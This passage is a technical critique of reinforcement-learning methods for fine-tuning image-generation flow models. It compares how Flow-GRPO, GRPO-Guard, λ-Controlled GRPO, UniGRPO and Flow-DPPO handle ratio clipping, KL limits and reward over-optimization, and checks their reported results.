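The clip range affects how we should interpret the benefit of mean correction. The mean-corrected variant has the same gradient as Flow-GRPO at the first update on each batch, so any benefit must come from later updates. Suppose λ is 9 at the last step the trainer uses, as in the earlier example, and the clip range stays at 0.0001. Flow-GRPO would then remove the gradients of 25% of bad samples and almost no good ones, or about 12.5% of all samples. After mean correction, clipping would affect only about 1.4% of both good and bad samples.

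In that case, mean correction would improve the gold score with far less clipping overall, so the benefit would have to come from treating good and bad samples equally or from dropping the displacement term in the gradient. If the mean-corrected run instead used a narrower range, stricter clipping could explain the improvement. The distinction matters in practice because a trainer could narrow the clip range without adopting any of GRPO-Guard's formulas.

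The missing settings also matter for the comparison between RatioNorm and TempFlow-GRPO's weighting. Their first updates are practically the same, so if the learning rates matched, the large difference in over-optimization would be evidence that later updates cause it, though not necessarily that clipping is responsible.

### Was failed clipping the root cause?

If failed clipping were the main cause of over-optimization, as Wang and colleagues argue, a working clip should prevent most of the damage. This prediction holds in three of the four comparisons in which the baseline's quality fell. The exception was SD3.5-M GenEval, where about 72% of the loss remained even though GRPO-Guard's clipping was active on both sides. Either the repaired clip was still too loose for this task or most of the damage had another cause.

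The lower learning rate is a competing explanation for the improvements. With an optimizer that normalizes the size of the gradient, the learning rate largely determines how far an update moves the weights. If the velocity change shrinks in proportion, cutting the learning rate to a third makes λ one ninth as large. A step with λ = 9 in the SD3.5-M baseline would then have λ = 1, where almost no samples fall outside either limit of the original clip range. Lowering the learning rate alone could therefore end Flow-GRPO's one-sided clipping, because the updates would rarely be large enough to trigger the clip.

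Smaller updates also keep the model closer to its original version over the same number of training steps. This could preserve image quality whether or not clipping works.

The matching proxy scores partly answer this objection. If the lower learning rate had only slowed training, the corrected models should have had lower proxy scores at the same step, but they did not. The match is less informative near the maximum score of 1 for GenEval accuracy and text accuracy, and the SD3.5-M runs reached 0.93 to 0.95. A baseline that learned quickly could reach that level early and then spend hundreds of steps damaging its images while its proxy score hardly changed. Comparing gold scores when each run's proxy score first reached, for example, 0.90 would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues plot both scores throughout training but tabulate only one checkpoint from each run.

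The GenEval runs on FLUX.1-dev are a better test. Their proxy scores of 0.80 and 0.81 were further from the ceiling of 1, and GRPO-Guard's learning rate was two thirds of the baseline's instead of one third. The gold average still differed by 0.14, the largest gap in the five comparisons. In the PickScore runs, where the proxy score has no ceiling at 1, GRPO-Guard achieved higher proxy and gold scores with one third of the baseline's learning rate. These results make it less likely that the learning rate alone explains the differences in gold score.

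GRPO-Guard may have done well in the FLUX.1-dev runs without equalizing the spread of DanceGRPO's log-ratios across denoising steps. RatioNorm makes that spread less equal on a grid whose steps get longer towards the end, and the runs may have used such a grid. If they did, the improvement could have come from recentring, the narrower clip range, the step weights or the lower learning rate.

Two more baselines would narrow down the possible explanations. One is Flow-GRPO with GRPO-Guard's learning rate, trained until it reaches GRPO-Guard's proxy score. The other is Flow-GRPO with a much narrower clip range and an unchanged ratio, which would show how much of the benefit comes from stricter clipping alone.

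Wang and colleagues also compared an over-optimized model with the original at several denoising steps by decoding the finished image that each model's predicted velocity implied. At high-noise steps, the over-optimized model's predictions were too simple and uniform, often showing only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and little of the surrounding scene. The model appeared to settle the layout too early. At low-noise steps, it no longer refined fine details properly, and noise and artifacts remained even at the end of denoising.

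Wang and colleagues attribute this damage to the missing limit on good samples. But all denoising steps share the same network, so an excessive update at one noise level can also change the output at others. Almost any overly aggressive training would therefore be likely to cause damage throughout the process. The reward could also explain the simple layouts. GenEval checks only the requested objects, so a detailed background earns no reward, and an empty one may make the objects easier to detect.

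Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't eliminate reward hacking that comes from a gap between the reward and actual quality. Clipping limits how far an update goes, whether or not the reward favors better images. They propose larger reward models that measure quality more comprehensively, but these would make training slower and more expensive because GRPO has to score many images for every prompt.

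### With a KL penalty

In the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues added a test of the KL penalty on text rendering, apparently in response to a reviewer. They trained Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard without the penalty and with it at a coefficient of 0.04.

The KL penalty made Flow-GRPO learn much more slowly. When both methods used the penalty, GRPO-Guard consistently learned faster and reached a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO. As with the ablation, the results appear only as curves. They show that the correction remains useful alongside a KL penalty, at least for this task and coefficient.

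Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, whereas GRPO-Guard removes potentially harmful updates and leaves harmless ones almost unchanged. The formula supports only part of this argument. Clipping is selective, but it selects samples by their corrected ratio and the sign of their advantage, neither of which measures whether an update will make images worse.

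The same KL coefficient may also be a weaker penalty in GRPO-Guard. At the second step of the example grid, GRPO-Guard makes the first update's reward gradient about 18 times larger than in Flow-GRPO. If the trainer doesn't scale the KL penalty by the same factor, the penalty at that step is about 18 times weaker relative to the reward gradient. This could partly explain GRPO-Guard's faster learning under the penalty. Testing several coefficients for each method and comparing gold scores at equal proxy scores would show which method offers the better trade-off.

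### RatioNorm in UniGRPO

*UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies RatioNorm to a model that writes a passage of reasoning before it draws an image. The paper starts from Bagel, an open model that generates both text and images, and trains both abilities with one reward. It cites *GRPO-Guard*'s argument that ordinary clipping fails to limit updates from good samples and so allows reward hacking, but reports no measurements of the ratio in its own model. Jie Liu, the first author, also led the Flow-GRPO work and is a co-author of *GRPO-Guard*, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement.

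They use a clip range of 0.000001 for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This is about as strict as GRPO-Guard's 0.000002 at 512 by 512 pixels if the latents have the same compression and number of channels. Their published objective doesn't include GRPO-Guard's weight for step length.

UniGRPO applies RatioNorm at the steps where the leftward shift should be smallest. To save computation, its sampler adds noise at only three consecutive denoising steps, chosen from roughly the first five of 25. With a timestep shift of 3, these steps all lie above about t = 0.9. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the same velocity change gives a λ about 800 times smaller at the step that starts from t = 0.94 than at the last of the 25 steps. The log-ratio is already nearly centred at these early steps, so recentring should make little difference. The narrow clip range could still matter, because Flow-GRPO's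 ordinary clip rarely acts at these steps.

The complete method raised the GenEval score from 0.82 for the starting model to 0.90. Liu and colleagues don't compare runs with and without RatioNorm, so this result doesn't measure its contribution. They do compare three ways of keeping the model close to its original version, and RatioNorm was presumably active in all of them:

- Without a penalty, the reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and the images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures.
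- With the usual KL penalty, the training reward was much lower, but grid-like artifacts still appeared by step 250, and the team stopped the run.
- With a penalty on the squared difference between the current and original velocities, training stayed stable and the images kept realistic textures.

If RatioNorm was active in the first two runs, it did not prevent reward hacking on its own or together with a KL penalty. That would be a less favourable result than in Wang and colleagues' KL test on SD3.5-M, although the models, rewards and trained steps all differ.

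Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak because it depends on the noise level. Like λ, the penalty is smallest at high-noise steps under Flow-GRPO's schedule, so it does little to stop the model from changing its velocity there. Their replacement penalizes velocity changes of the same size equally at every noise level.

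## Can the correction be computed from the sampler's own noise?

The log-ratio's expected mean and spread can be calculated from the step noise and the two step means. *λ-Controlled GRPO*, which Wang, Priye and colleagues published in September 2026, uses this calculation to standardize each log-ratio and also weakens the loss at steps where the model has moved too far. In short training runs on SD3.5-M, it scored slightly higher than RatioNorm on two tasks. But the scores were close to those of untrained models, and the published results don't test whether the method reduces over-optimization.

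### The charge against GRPO-Guard

Wang, Priye and colleagues describe GRPO-Guard as an empirical stabilizer that corrects symptoms. They say it recentres measured ratios after training has become unstable, rather than deriving the correction from the sampler's Gaussian distribution. They identify the path variance λ as the underlying cause, because it determines the shift and spread of the ratios, the uneven clipping and the loss of usable samples.

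This criticism is wrong about the centring, because the term that GRPO-Guard adds to the log-ratio is exactly λ/2, which Wang and colleagues derived from the Gaussian densities. Both methods calculate this term from the same two means. The newer method doesn't predict the shift before an update either, since it needs the updated model's mean.

GRPO-Guard and λ-Controlled GRPO differ mainly in what they do after centring the log-ratio. GRPO-Guard multiplies the centred log-ratio by the step noise, while λ-Controlled GRPO divides it by the log-ratio's predicted standard deviation. λ-Controlled GRPO also sets an explicit budget for λ, which GRPO-Guard lacks.

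### From two means to a calibrated ratio

For each stored denoising step, the trainer works as follows:

1. It subtracts the old mean from the current mean, divides each coordinate's difference by the step noise, and squares the results.
2. It averages the squares over the latent's D coordinates to get the centre term, λ/D, and divides by D again to get the variance term, λ/D².
3. It adds half the centre term to the mean-reduced log-ratio and divides the sum by the square root of the variance term. The result is a standardized value, u.
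4. It computes the calibrated ratio, exp(ε·u − ε²/2), where ε is the clip range.
5. It puts this ratio into PPO's clipped objective.
6. It multiplies the step's loss by min(1, √(τ / centre term)), where τ is the budget and the centre term is a batch average.

If a sample's noise is independent of the update, u is a standard normal variable. The logarithm of the calibrated ratio then has a standard deviation of ε, so the ratio typically varies by about the width of the clip range. Subtracting ε²/2 from the logarithm makes the ratio's average 1, a property the mean-reduced ratio had lost. Wang, Priye and colleagues use ε = 0.2 for text rendering and 0.1 for PickScore, far above Flow-GRPO's 0.0001, because the rescaling makes the log-ratio much larger.

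### The distance moved drops out of the ratio

The centred, mean-reduced log-ratio is (z·d)/(s·D), and its standard deviation is |d|/(s·D). Dividing the first by the second gives

u = (z·d)/|d|

This is the component of the sampler's noise in the direction that the mean moved. It does not depend on how far the mean moved.

A good image with z·d = 1.2 at a step where |d| = 0.6 has a standardized value u of 2. With ε = 0.2, its calibrated ratio is exp(0.38), or 1.46, so clipping removes its gradient. If the mean had moved only a hundredth as far in the same direction, u would still be 2 and clipping would still remove the gradient.

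The table below compares this behaviour with GRPO-Guard's for a step noise of 0.2, D = 65,536 and the text-rendering budget. The percentages are calculated from the normal distribution, assuming fresh samples.

| Size of d | λ | Centre term, λ/D | Outside the band on each side, GRPO-Guard | Outside the band on each side, λ-Controlled GRPO | Loss weight from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.000004 | 9.5% | 15.5% | 1 |
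| 0.6 | 9 | 0.00014 | 41% | 15.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0015 | 47% | 15.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.038 | 49% | 15.5% | 0.52 |

GRPO-Guard removes more gradients as the model moves further, whereas λ-Controlled GRPO removes the same share however far the model has moved, so the latter's clipping is not a trust region. λ-Controlled GRPO discards the good images whose noise pointed most strongly along the update and the bad images whose noise pointed most strongly against it.

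The clip range doesn't control how strict the clipping is either. The target standard deviation equals ε, so samples leave the band at about one standard deviation whatever ε is. At ε = 0.1, which Wang, Priye and colleagues call the tighter setting, 15.8% of fresh samples fall outside the band on each side, compared with 15.5% at ε = 0.2. Halving ε mainly halves the gradient, and an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels that change.

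Standardization does restrain movement in another way. The trainer treats the centre and variance terms as constants when it computes gradients, so from the second update on the gradient scale is

ε·(z − d/s)/|Δv|

The noise part shrinks as the velocity change Δv grows, though Adam offsets much of any overall shrinkage. The noise part no longer depends on the step noise or step length, so steps with equal velocity changes contribute equally, as they do with GRPO-Guard's step weights. At the first update on a batch, however, Δv is zero, and only a small constant in the denominator keeps the gradient finite. The gradients then differ between steps just as they do in Flow-GRPO, by a factor of 22 on the shifted grid.

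That constant may matter because the variance term is only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ at λ = 9. A constant of 10⁻⁸, a common default, would be almost five times as large and would reduce the spread of the log-ratio to 42% of its target, so some dependence on distance would remain. Wang, Priye and colleagues don't report the value they used.

### What the budget allows

Because clipping no longer responds to distance, the budget has to limit how far the model moves. Wang, Priye and colleagues derive it from the effective sample size, which for a full likelihood ratio is a share exp(−λ) of the actual number. Over several denoising steps the values of λ add up, so retaining a share q over the late steps requires an average λ of

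τ = −log(q) / (number of late steps)

With five late steps, q = 0.95 gives τ = 0.01026 and q = 0.99 gives τ = 0.00201. The text-rendering experiments use q = 0.95, and the PickScore experiments use q = 0.99.

The derivation uses λ for the whole latent, but the trainer compares τ with the centre term, λ/D. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, a centre term of 0.01026 corresponds to λ = 672. If all five late steps reached that level, the effective share would be exp(−3,362), or about 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁰, under the full ratio. Under the averaged ratio, whose log-variance is λ/D², it would be 99.99992%. Neither share is 95%, so q is a tuning parameter and not the fraction of samples retained. Retaining 95% under the full ratio would require a centre term below 0.00000016.

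The text-rendering budget allows each coordinate's mean to shift by about 10% of the step noise. In the Flow-GRPO example with λ = 9, where clipping already removed a quarter of bad samples, the shift was 1.2%. An advantage of a per-coordinate budget is that it allows the same relative shift at any image size.

Exceeding the budget only reduces the weight on the loss. At four times the budget, the weight is one half. If most steps exceed the budget by similar amounts, Adam will largely cancel the reduction.

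Wang, Priye and colleagues also tested a stricter control, which they call primal-dual. It adds a penalty to the RatioNorm loss when the average centre term over the late steps exceeds τ. The trainer strengthens the penalty while a running average is above τ and weakens it afterwards. Gradients pass through the centre term, so the penalty pulls the current mean back towards the old one.

In a stress test on the tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3, this controller reduced the final step's centre term from 0.998 to 0.166 and improved the reward in all three paired runs. Without the controller, a typical coordinate moved by a full unit of step noise, which is extreme. The test shows that a trainer can control λ, but the same controller scored lowest on SD3.5-M text rendering.

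### Text rendering on SD3.5-M

In their main experiments, Wang, Priye and colleagues fine-tuned SD3.5-M with LoRA on one GPU, using smaller groups, fewer batches and shorter training than the public Flow-GRPO configuration. They chose each method's checkpoint on 256 prompts and evaluated it on another 762. They call their baseline "empirical RatioNorm" but don't give its formula or clip range, so it may differ from GRPO-Guard.

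| Method | Training step | Text reward, 256 selection prompts | Text reward, 762 test prompts | Exact matches, test | Substring matches, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RatioNorm | 40 | 0.5744 | 0.5632 | 12.99% | 19.29% |
| Primal-dual | 80 | 0.5643 | 0.5501 | 12.07% | 16.80% |
| λ-Controlled GRPO | 80 | 0.5657 | 0.5831 | 14.44% | 22.83% |

λ-Controlled GRPO scored 0.0199 higher in reward than RatioNorm on the test prompts, but RatioNorm was ahead by 0.0087 on the selection prompts, so the order of the two methods depends on the sample of prompts. Exact matches increased from 99 to 110 out of 762 images, a difference of less than one standard error if the two sets of images are treated as independent samples. The gain in substring matches, which also count partial renderings of the requested text, is about 1.7 standard errors.

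The low scores are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues measured a text accuracy of 0.58 for SD3.5-M before any training, and full-length Flow-GRPO training raises it above 0.9. Wang, Priye and colleagues don't report a score for the untrained model under their own settings, which may differ. Still, their result of 0.5831 suggests that the model learned very little of the task in these runs, so we can't tell from them how the method behaves later in training, when over-optimization appears.

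The budget probably had little to do with this result. The centre term for λ-Controlled GRPO averaged 0.000332 over the late steps, about a thirtieth of τ. Even if one step accounted for the entire sum, its term would have been only 0.0017, still below τ. The loss weight was therefore 1 at every late step when this was measured, and any benefit at those steps came from the calibrated ratio.

### PickScore on SD3.5-M

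The PickScore result is statistically clearer. On 762 test prompts, λ-Controlled GRPO averaged 0.8358 and RatioNorm averaged 0.8283. λ-Controlled GRPO scored higher on 467 prompts (61.3%), and the 95% confidence interval for its average gain is 0.0059 to 0.0092. The interval reflects only variation between prompts, so it shows that these two checkpoints differ but not how much the gain would vary if the team repeated the training.

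These scores appear to be ordinary PickScores divided by 26. If so, the two models scored 21.7 and 21.5 on the usual scale. Wang and colleagues reported 21.5 for the untrained model and 23.1 after full Flow-GRPO training, so the gain here is again small compared with the gain from longer training.

Wang, Priye and colleagues attribute RatioNorm's weaker performance to uncontrolled path variance. Their scores on the 256 selection prompts can be used to check this explanation. The table lists each checkpoint's score and the average late-step centre term as a multiple of the budget.

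| Training step | RatioNorm score | RatioNorm centre term / τ | λ-Controlled GRPO score | λ-Controlled GRPO centre term / τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8325 | 0.02 | 0.8365 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.8266 | 0.03 | 0.8373 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.8126 | 3.4 | 0.8380 | 1.7 |

RatioNorm's score had already started to fall when it was using only 3% of the budget, although its largest drop coincided with its jump to 3.4 times the budget. λ-Controlled GRPO improved throughout, even though it exceeded the budget at two of the three checkpoints. At step 40, it scored higher than RatioNorm with a centre term about 120 times as large. These six measurements don't support path variance as the main cause of the decline, and they contradict the abstract's claim that the method keeps late-step path variance within its budget.

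The experiments also don't measure over-optimization. The PickScore runs use the training reward for evaluation. The text-rendering tables include only text metrics, so a model that produced clearer text but worse images would look like an improvement. Wang, Priye and colleagues mention PickScore and CLIP as optional quality checks for text rendering but publish no scores from them.

### FLUX.1-dev

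A separate set of runs on eight GPUs compared three methods on FLUX.1-dev, with one random seed. Clip fractions are averages over the 50 updates before each selected checkpoint.

| Task | Score, Flow-GRPO | Score, RatioNorm | Score, λ-Controlled GRPO | Clip fraction, Flow-GRPO | Clip fraction, RatioNorm | Clip fraction, λ-Controlled GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.8430 | 0.8383 | 0.8429 | 0.961 | 0.888 | 0.089 |
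| Text | 0.6434 | 0.6453 | 0.6606 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.060 |
| GenEval | 0.6545 | 0.6569 | 0.6538 | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.100 |

On PickScore, λ-Controlled GRPO beat RatioNorm but tied with untuned Flow-GRPO. Its lead in text rendering was within the margin of error, and the three methods were statistically indistinguishable on GenEval. Wang, Priye and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are uneven and consider the tenfold drop in clipping their most consistent finding.

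That drop follows mostly from the method's design. The calibrated ratio has a fixed spread, so about 31% of fresh samples fall outside the band after any update, and only half of these would lose their gradients. The reported clip fraction of 6 to 10% is lower, perhaps because the first update after sampling clips nothing or because the small constant in the denominator reduces the spread. A smaller target variance would lower the clip fraction further without making the model more stable. The paper warns that its clip fractions are not directly comparable between methods.

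### Why were the baselines' clip fractions so high?

Flow-GRPO's clip fractions of 96 to 99% are hard to reconcile with GRPO-Guard's measurements on SD3.5-M, where substantial clipping occurred at only one step. The clip fractions must include every ratio outside the band, even those that keep their gradients, because a ratio below the lower limit removes the gradient only when the sample's advantage is negative.

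Large updates alone are an unlikely explanation. With a clip range of 0.0001 and D = 65,536, λ must be about 33 for 96% of samples to fall below the lower limit. The 96% is an average over all the trained steps, so the noisy steps would need similar values of λ. On the shifted ten-step grid, with equal velocity changes, a λ of 33 at the second step would mean a λ of about 16,000 at the last, where each coordinate's mean would have moved by half the step noise.

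The number of updates per batch also limits the average clip fraction. If sampling and training agree exactly, the first update adds nothing to it, so with two updates per batch the average can't exceed 50%. Reaching 96% would take at least 26 updates per batch, and 99% would take about 100. Wang, Priye and colleagues don't report how many these runs used. Many small updates per batch could explain the figures, but only if the ratios left the band almost immediately.

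Numerical error is a more plausible cause, because it can push ratios outside the band from the first update. Liu and colleagues warn in the Flow-GRPO instructions that FLUX can't produce valid images in fp16 and has to train in the less precise bfloat16 format. They also found that SD3's output changes slightly with batch size, so they use the same batch size for sampling and training. A mismatch of about 2.3% of the step noise in each coordinate would have the same effect as λ = 33. At a step noise of 0.2, that mismatch is 0.0045. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to bfloat16 can cause an error nearly that large, 0.004. Noisier steps would need a larger mismatch, so rounding of this size may not account for the whole figure.

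RatioNorm's high fractions are easier to explain if the baseline used GRPO-Guard's clip range of 0.000002. With that range, a displacement |d| of 0.9 puts 89% of ratios outside, and a displacement of 2.9 puts 96% outside. These displacements correspond to average movements of only 0.004 and 0.011 per coordinate.

The consistency test in the Flow-GRPO instructions would show how much of the FLUX clipping comes from software. Clip fractions for each denoising step and each side of the band would show where the rest occurs. Without these measurements, we can't conclude from the FLUX figures that Flow-GRPO's updates were too large, especially since Flow-GRPO matched the new method on PickScore while 96% of its ratios fell outside the band.

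## Should a limit on KL divergence replace clipping?

Flow-DPPO replaces the clip on the importance ratio with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and updated models at each denoising step. Ping and colleagues, who published the method in June 2026, argue that a single ratio depends too much on the noise in one sample, while the KL divergence between two Gaussian steps can be computed exactly with almost no effort. In most of their experiments, Flow-DPPO reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO and drifted less from the pretrained model. But its limit was far tighter than the clip it replaced, so the results don't establish that KL divergence is the better quantity to limit.

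### One sample or the whole distribution

The method adapts Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed for language models in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Their argument starts from the total variation divergence, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the average of |r − 1| over samples from the old model, so the ratio from a single sample often estimates it poorly.

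For example, suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the sample, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If another update lowers a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO keeps the gradient, although 19% of the probability has moved. DPPO limits the divergence instead. Storing the probabilities of a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues approximate the divergence by grouping most tokens together.

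Flow models don't need the approximation. The KL divergence between two Gaussian steps is exactly λ/2, and the total variation divergence is

2Φ(√λ/2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both rise with λ, so limiting one limits the other. The trainer can compute λ at almost no extra cost from the same two means as GRPO-Guard.

The KL divergence can be computed exactly for one step from one latent. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for robot policies, points out that the KL divergence between the distributions of finished samples has no closed form. The sum of the per-step divergences is only an upper bound on that divergence.

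Ping and colleagues illustrate the noise problem with a KL divergence of 0.5 and a clip range of 0.2. The log-ratio then has a standard deviation of 1, so noise alone pushes many samples outside the clip range. But their Flow-GRPO baseline uses a clip range of 0.0001. If the code averages the log-ratio over 65,536 coordinates, this range lets the full log-ratio move by 6.55 in either direction. At a KL divergence of 0.5, those limits are at least six standard deviations from the centre of the log-ratio's distribution, so noise causes almost no clipping and the argument doesn't apply to the baseline.

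They also describe a mean ratio below 1 as intrinsic to Gaussian policies. That is true only of the averaged ratio, since the exact ratio always has mean 1.

### The policy-improvement bound

Trust-region theory offers a reason to limit divergence at every step. Let J be a model's average reward, N the number of random denoising steps, ξ the largest possible absolute reward, and T the largest total variation divergence at any step from any latent. Ping and colleagues prove that

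J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − 2ξN(N − 1)·T²

where L is the improvement estimated from the old model's samples: the average of the reward times the sum of (r − 1) over the steps. In words, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus a penalty that grows with the square of the largest change. The penalty exists because a change at one step also changes the latents that later steps receive, and L ignores this effect.

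Ping and colleagues use a KL threshold of 0.0000001 with Flow-GRPO's sampler. If the threshold applies to KL divergence averaged over the latent's 65,536 coordinates, as in verl-omni's version, the whole-latent KL divergence at the threshold is 0.0066 and T is 0.046. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty would then be 0.38 with ten random steps and 0.025 with three. The ten-step penalty would be much larger than the gain from an ordinary update.

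The experiments use three random steps, drawn from the first half of the denoising process, and leave the others deterministic to speed up training. But an update also changes the network's output at the deterministic steps. Two deterministic steps that lead to different latents have a total variation divergence of 1, so the bound is not useful for those changes. The bound also requires a limit at every possible latent, while the trainer checks only the latents it sampled. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not justify the claim that a per-step threshold ensures steady improvement.

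### KL divergence under two samplers

For Flow-GRPO's sampler, the KL divergence is half of λ, so it can be written in terms of the velocity change Δv using the earlier formula for λ. The other sampler that Ping and colleagues use, CPS, comes from *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025). It addresses the excess noise that the standard sampler leaves in the latent when steps are long. With ten even steps and η = 0.7, for example, the latent at t = 0.1 should contain noise of size 0.1, but the standard sampler's step from t = 0.2 leaves about 0.13.

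CPS builds the next latent directly from the network's estimates of the finished image, x̂₀, and of the noise, x̂₁. With t′ = t − dt for the time at which the step ends,

x_next = (1 − t′)·x̂₀ + t′·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂₁ + t′·sin(ηπ/2)·z

The squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, so the old and fresh noise together have size t′ for any η between 0 and 1. The step noise is t′·sin(ηπ/2), and the KL divergence is

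KL = c²·|Δv|² / (2·t′²·sin²(ηπ/2))

c = t(1 − t′) − t′(1 − t)·cos(ηπ/2)

The original CPS method leaves out the division by twice the squared step noise. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which uses CPS to train reasoning in latent space, defends this choice on the grounds that the division puts too much weight on late, low-noise steps. Ping and colleagues restore the division because they want a stricter limit at those steps, where they say small velocity changes affect the output most. But the same velocity change alters the predicted finished image less at late steps than at early ones, so a stricter limit there needs another justification.

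Their written algorithm conflicts with this choice because it compares the threshold with |d|² alone. They call the two versions equivalent up to rescaling in the appendix, but the scale depends on the step noise, so a single threshold makes them equivalent only within a single step. On the ten-step grid with a shift of 3, a fixed limit on |d|² would allow about 13 times as much KL divergence at the last step as at the second.

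### What the mask blocks

Flow-DPPO multiplies each sample's term r·A by a mask that is either 0 or 1. The mask is 0, which blocks the gradient, only if the KL divergence exceeds the threshold and one of these conditions holds:

- the image is good and its ratio is above 1
- the image is bad and its ratio is below 1

As in PPO, these are the cases where the gradient appears to push the model further from the old one. Otherwise the mask keeps the gradient, however large the divergence.

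The table applies both rules to four images that differ only in noise and advantage, at a step with s = 0.2 and |d| = 0.6. The KL divergence is 4.5 for all of them, or 0.00007 per coordinate, well above the threshold.

| Image | z·d | Full log-ratio | Averaged ratio | Clipping at 0.0001 | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, average noise | 0 | −4.5 | 0.999931 | gradient kept | gradient blocked |
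| Bad, noise against the update | −1.2 | −10.5 | 0.999840 | gradient removed | gradient blocked |
| Good, noise along the update | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.000023 | gradient kept | gradient blocked |
| Good, average noise | 0 | −4.5 | 0.999931 | gradient kept | gradient kept |

Clipping treats the two bad images differently, although the model has moved equally far for both. Flow-DPPO blocks the updates from both, but it treats the two good images differently because the noise still determines whether their ratios are above or below 1.

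The thresholds also differ greatly in strictness. Flow-DPPO starts blocking at λ = 0.013, when a typical coordinate's mean has moved by 0.045% of the step noise. Flow-GRPO's clip rarely affects any sample until λ reaches several units. The clip would need a range of about 0.0000017 to start cutting samples at a similar displacement. Ping and colleagues kept the usual 0.0001 and trained only on early steps, where λ tends to be smallest, so their Flow-GRPO baseline probably ran with almost no effective clipping.

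GRPO-Guard's clip range of 0.000004 is closer to Flow-DPPO's limit but still looser. At the noise levels of the early steps, it would remove less than 1% of gradients at the displacement where Flow-DPPO starts to block about half of them.

### Rewards and drift

Ping and colleagues trained SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX2-klein-base-9B (FLUX2-9B), a newer model from Black Forest Labs. Their main task was GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval with 800 test prompts. "Single" runs used only the GenEval2 reward, while "multi" runs weighted GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 equally. The next table shows final GenEval2 scores. Flow-CPS is Flow-GRPO with the CPS sampler.

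| Method | SD3.5-M, single | SD3.5-M, multi | FLUX2-9B, single | FLUX2-9B, multi | FLUX2-9B, single with guidance | FLUX.1-dev, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 39.9 | 84.5 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 87.8 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 47.8 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 78.8 | 87.6 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 48.1 | 85.1 | 57.7 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Flow-CPS | 74.8 | 44.6 | 82.7 | 47.1 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 51.6 | 92.6 | 55.2 | 91.0 | 91.6 |

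With the same sampler, Flow-DPPO beat Flow-GRPO in all six settings, and Flow-DPPO with CPS beat Flow-CPS in all six. The results against GRPO-Guard were less consistent. With several rewards, Flow-DPPO's largest lead was on FLUX2-9B, where it scored 57.7 to GRPO-Guard's 49.0, but it led by only 0.3 points on SD3.5-M. With a single reward, GRPO-Guard scored 6.9 points higher than Flow-DPPO and also beat Flow-DPPO with CPS.

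The sampler also matters. On SD3.5-M with a single reward, replacing Flow-GRPO's sampler with CPS added 18 points without changing the trust region, while switching to Flow-DPPO's mask added 22.

In the single-reward runs, HPSv2 on ordinary prompts can serve as a gold score because training didn't use it. The table compares it with the KL divergence from the pretrained model, in thousandths.

| Method | HPSv2, SD3.5-M | HPSv2, FLUX2-9B | HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev | KL, SD3.5-M | KL, FLUX2-9B |
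|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.304 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.206 | 0.280 | 0.311 | 2.34 | 0.77 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.214 | 0.167 | 0.276 | 2.05 | 1.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.300 | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| Flow-CPS | 0.220 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 2.41 | 0.24 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.305 | 1.60 | 0.68 |

The best evidence for Flow-DPPO comes from SD3.5-M. Compared with Flow-GRPO, Flow-DPPO learned much more of the task, drifted half as far and improved the gold score. GRPO-Guard learned still more, but its gold score barely exceeded the pretrained model's. On FLUX.1-dev, Flow-DPPO's gold score was lower than Flow-GRPO's, so the advantage doesn't hold for every model.

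These runs also test GRPO-Guard independently of the team that developed it. It greatly improved on Flow-GRPO for SD3.5-M, in line with the original results. On FLUX2-9B, however, it moved the model further from its pretrained version than Flow-GRPO did in all three settings, and training with a single reward lowered the HPSv2 score far below the pretrained model's. It also lowered HPSv2 on FLUX.1-dev, whereas Flow-GRPO raised it.

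The learning rate may explain part of this. Ping and colleagues list one rate, 0.0003, for all models, whereas the GRPO-Guard paper reports lower rates for its method. If they also ran GRPO-Guard at 0.0003, its success on SD3.5-M didn't depend on a lower rate than the baseline's, but the rate may have been too high for the FLUX models. Recentring probably contributed little to either result, because the ratios at early steps are almost centred already.

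The main comparison took about 90,000 GPU hours, so repeating it would be expensive. The final scores have no error bars, and differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

### Ablations and sample reuse

Ping and colleagues varied the threshold and the direction condition on SD3.5-M with CPS. A threshold of 0.00001 made training less stable and lowered the final score. A threshold of 0.0000001 slowed early learning but made training more stable and slightly raised the final score. This suggests that strictness accounts for part of the gain over Flow-GRPO, since even the loosest of these thresholds is stricter than Flow-GRPO's clip.

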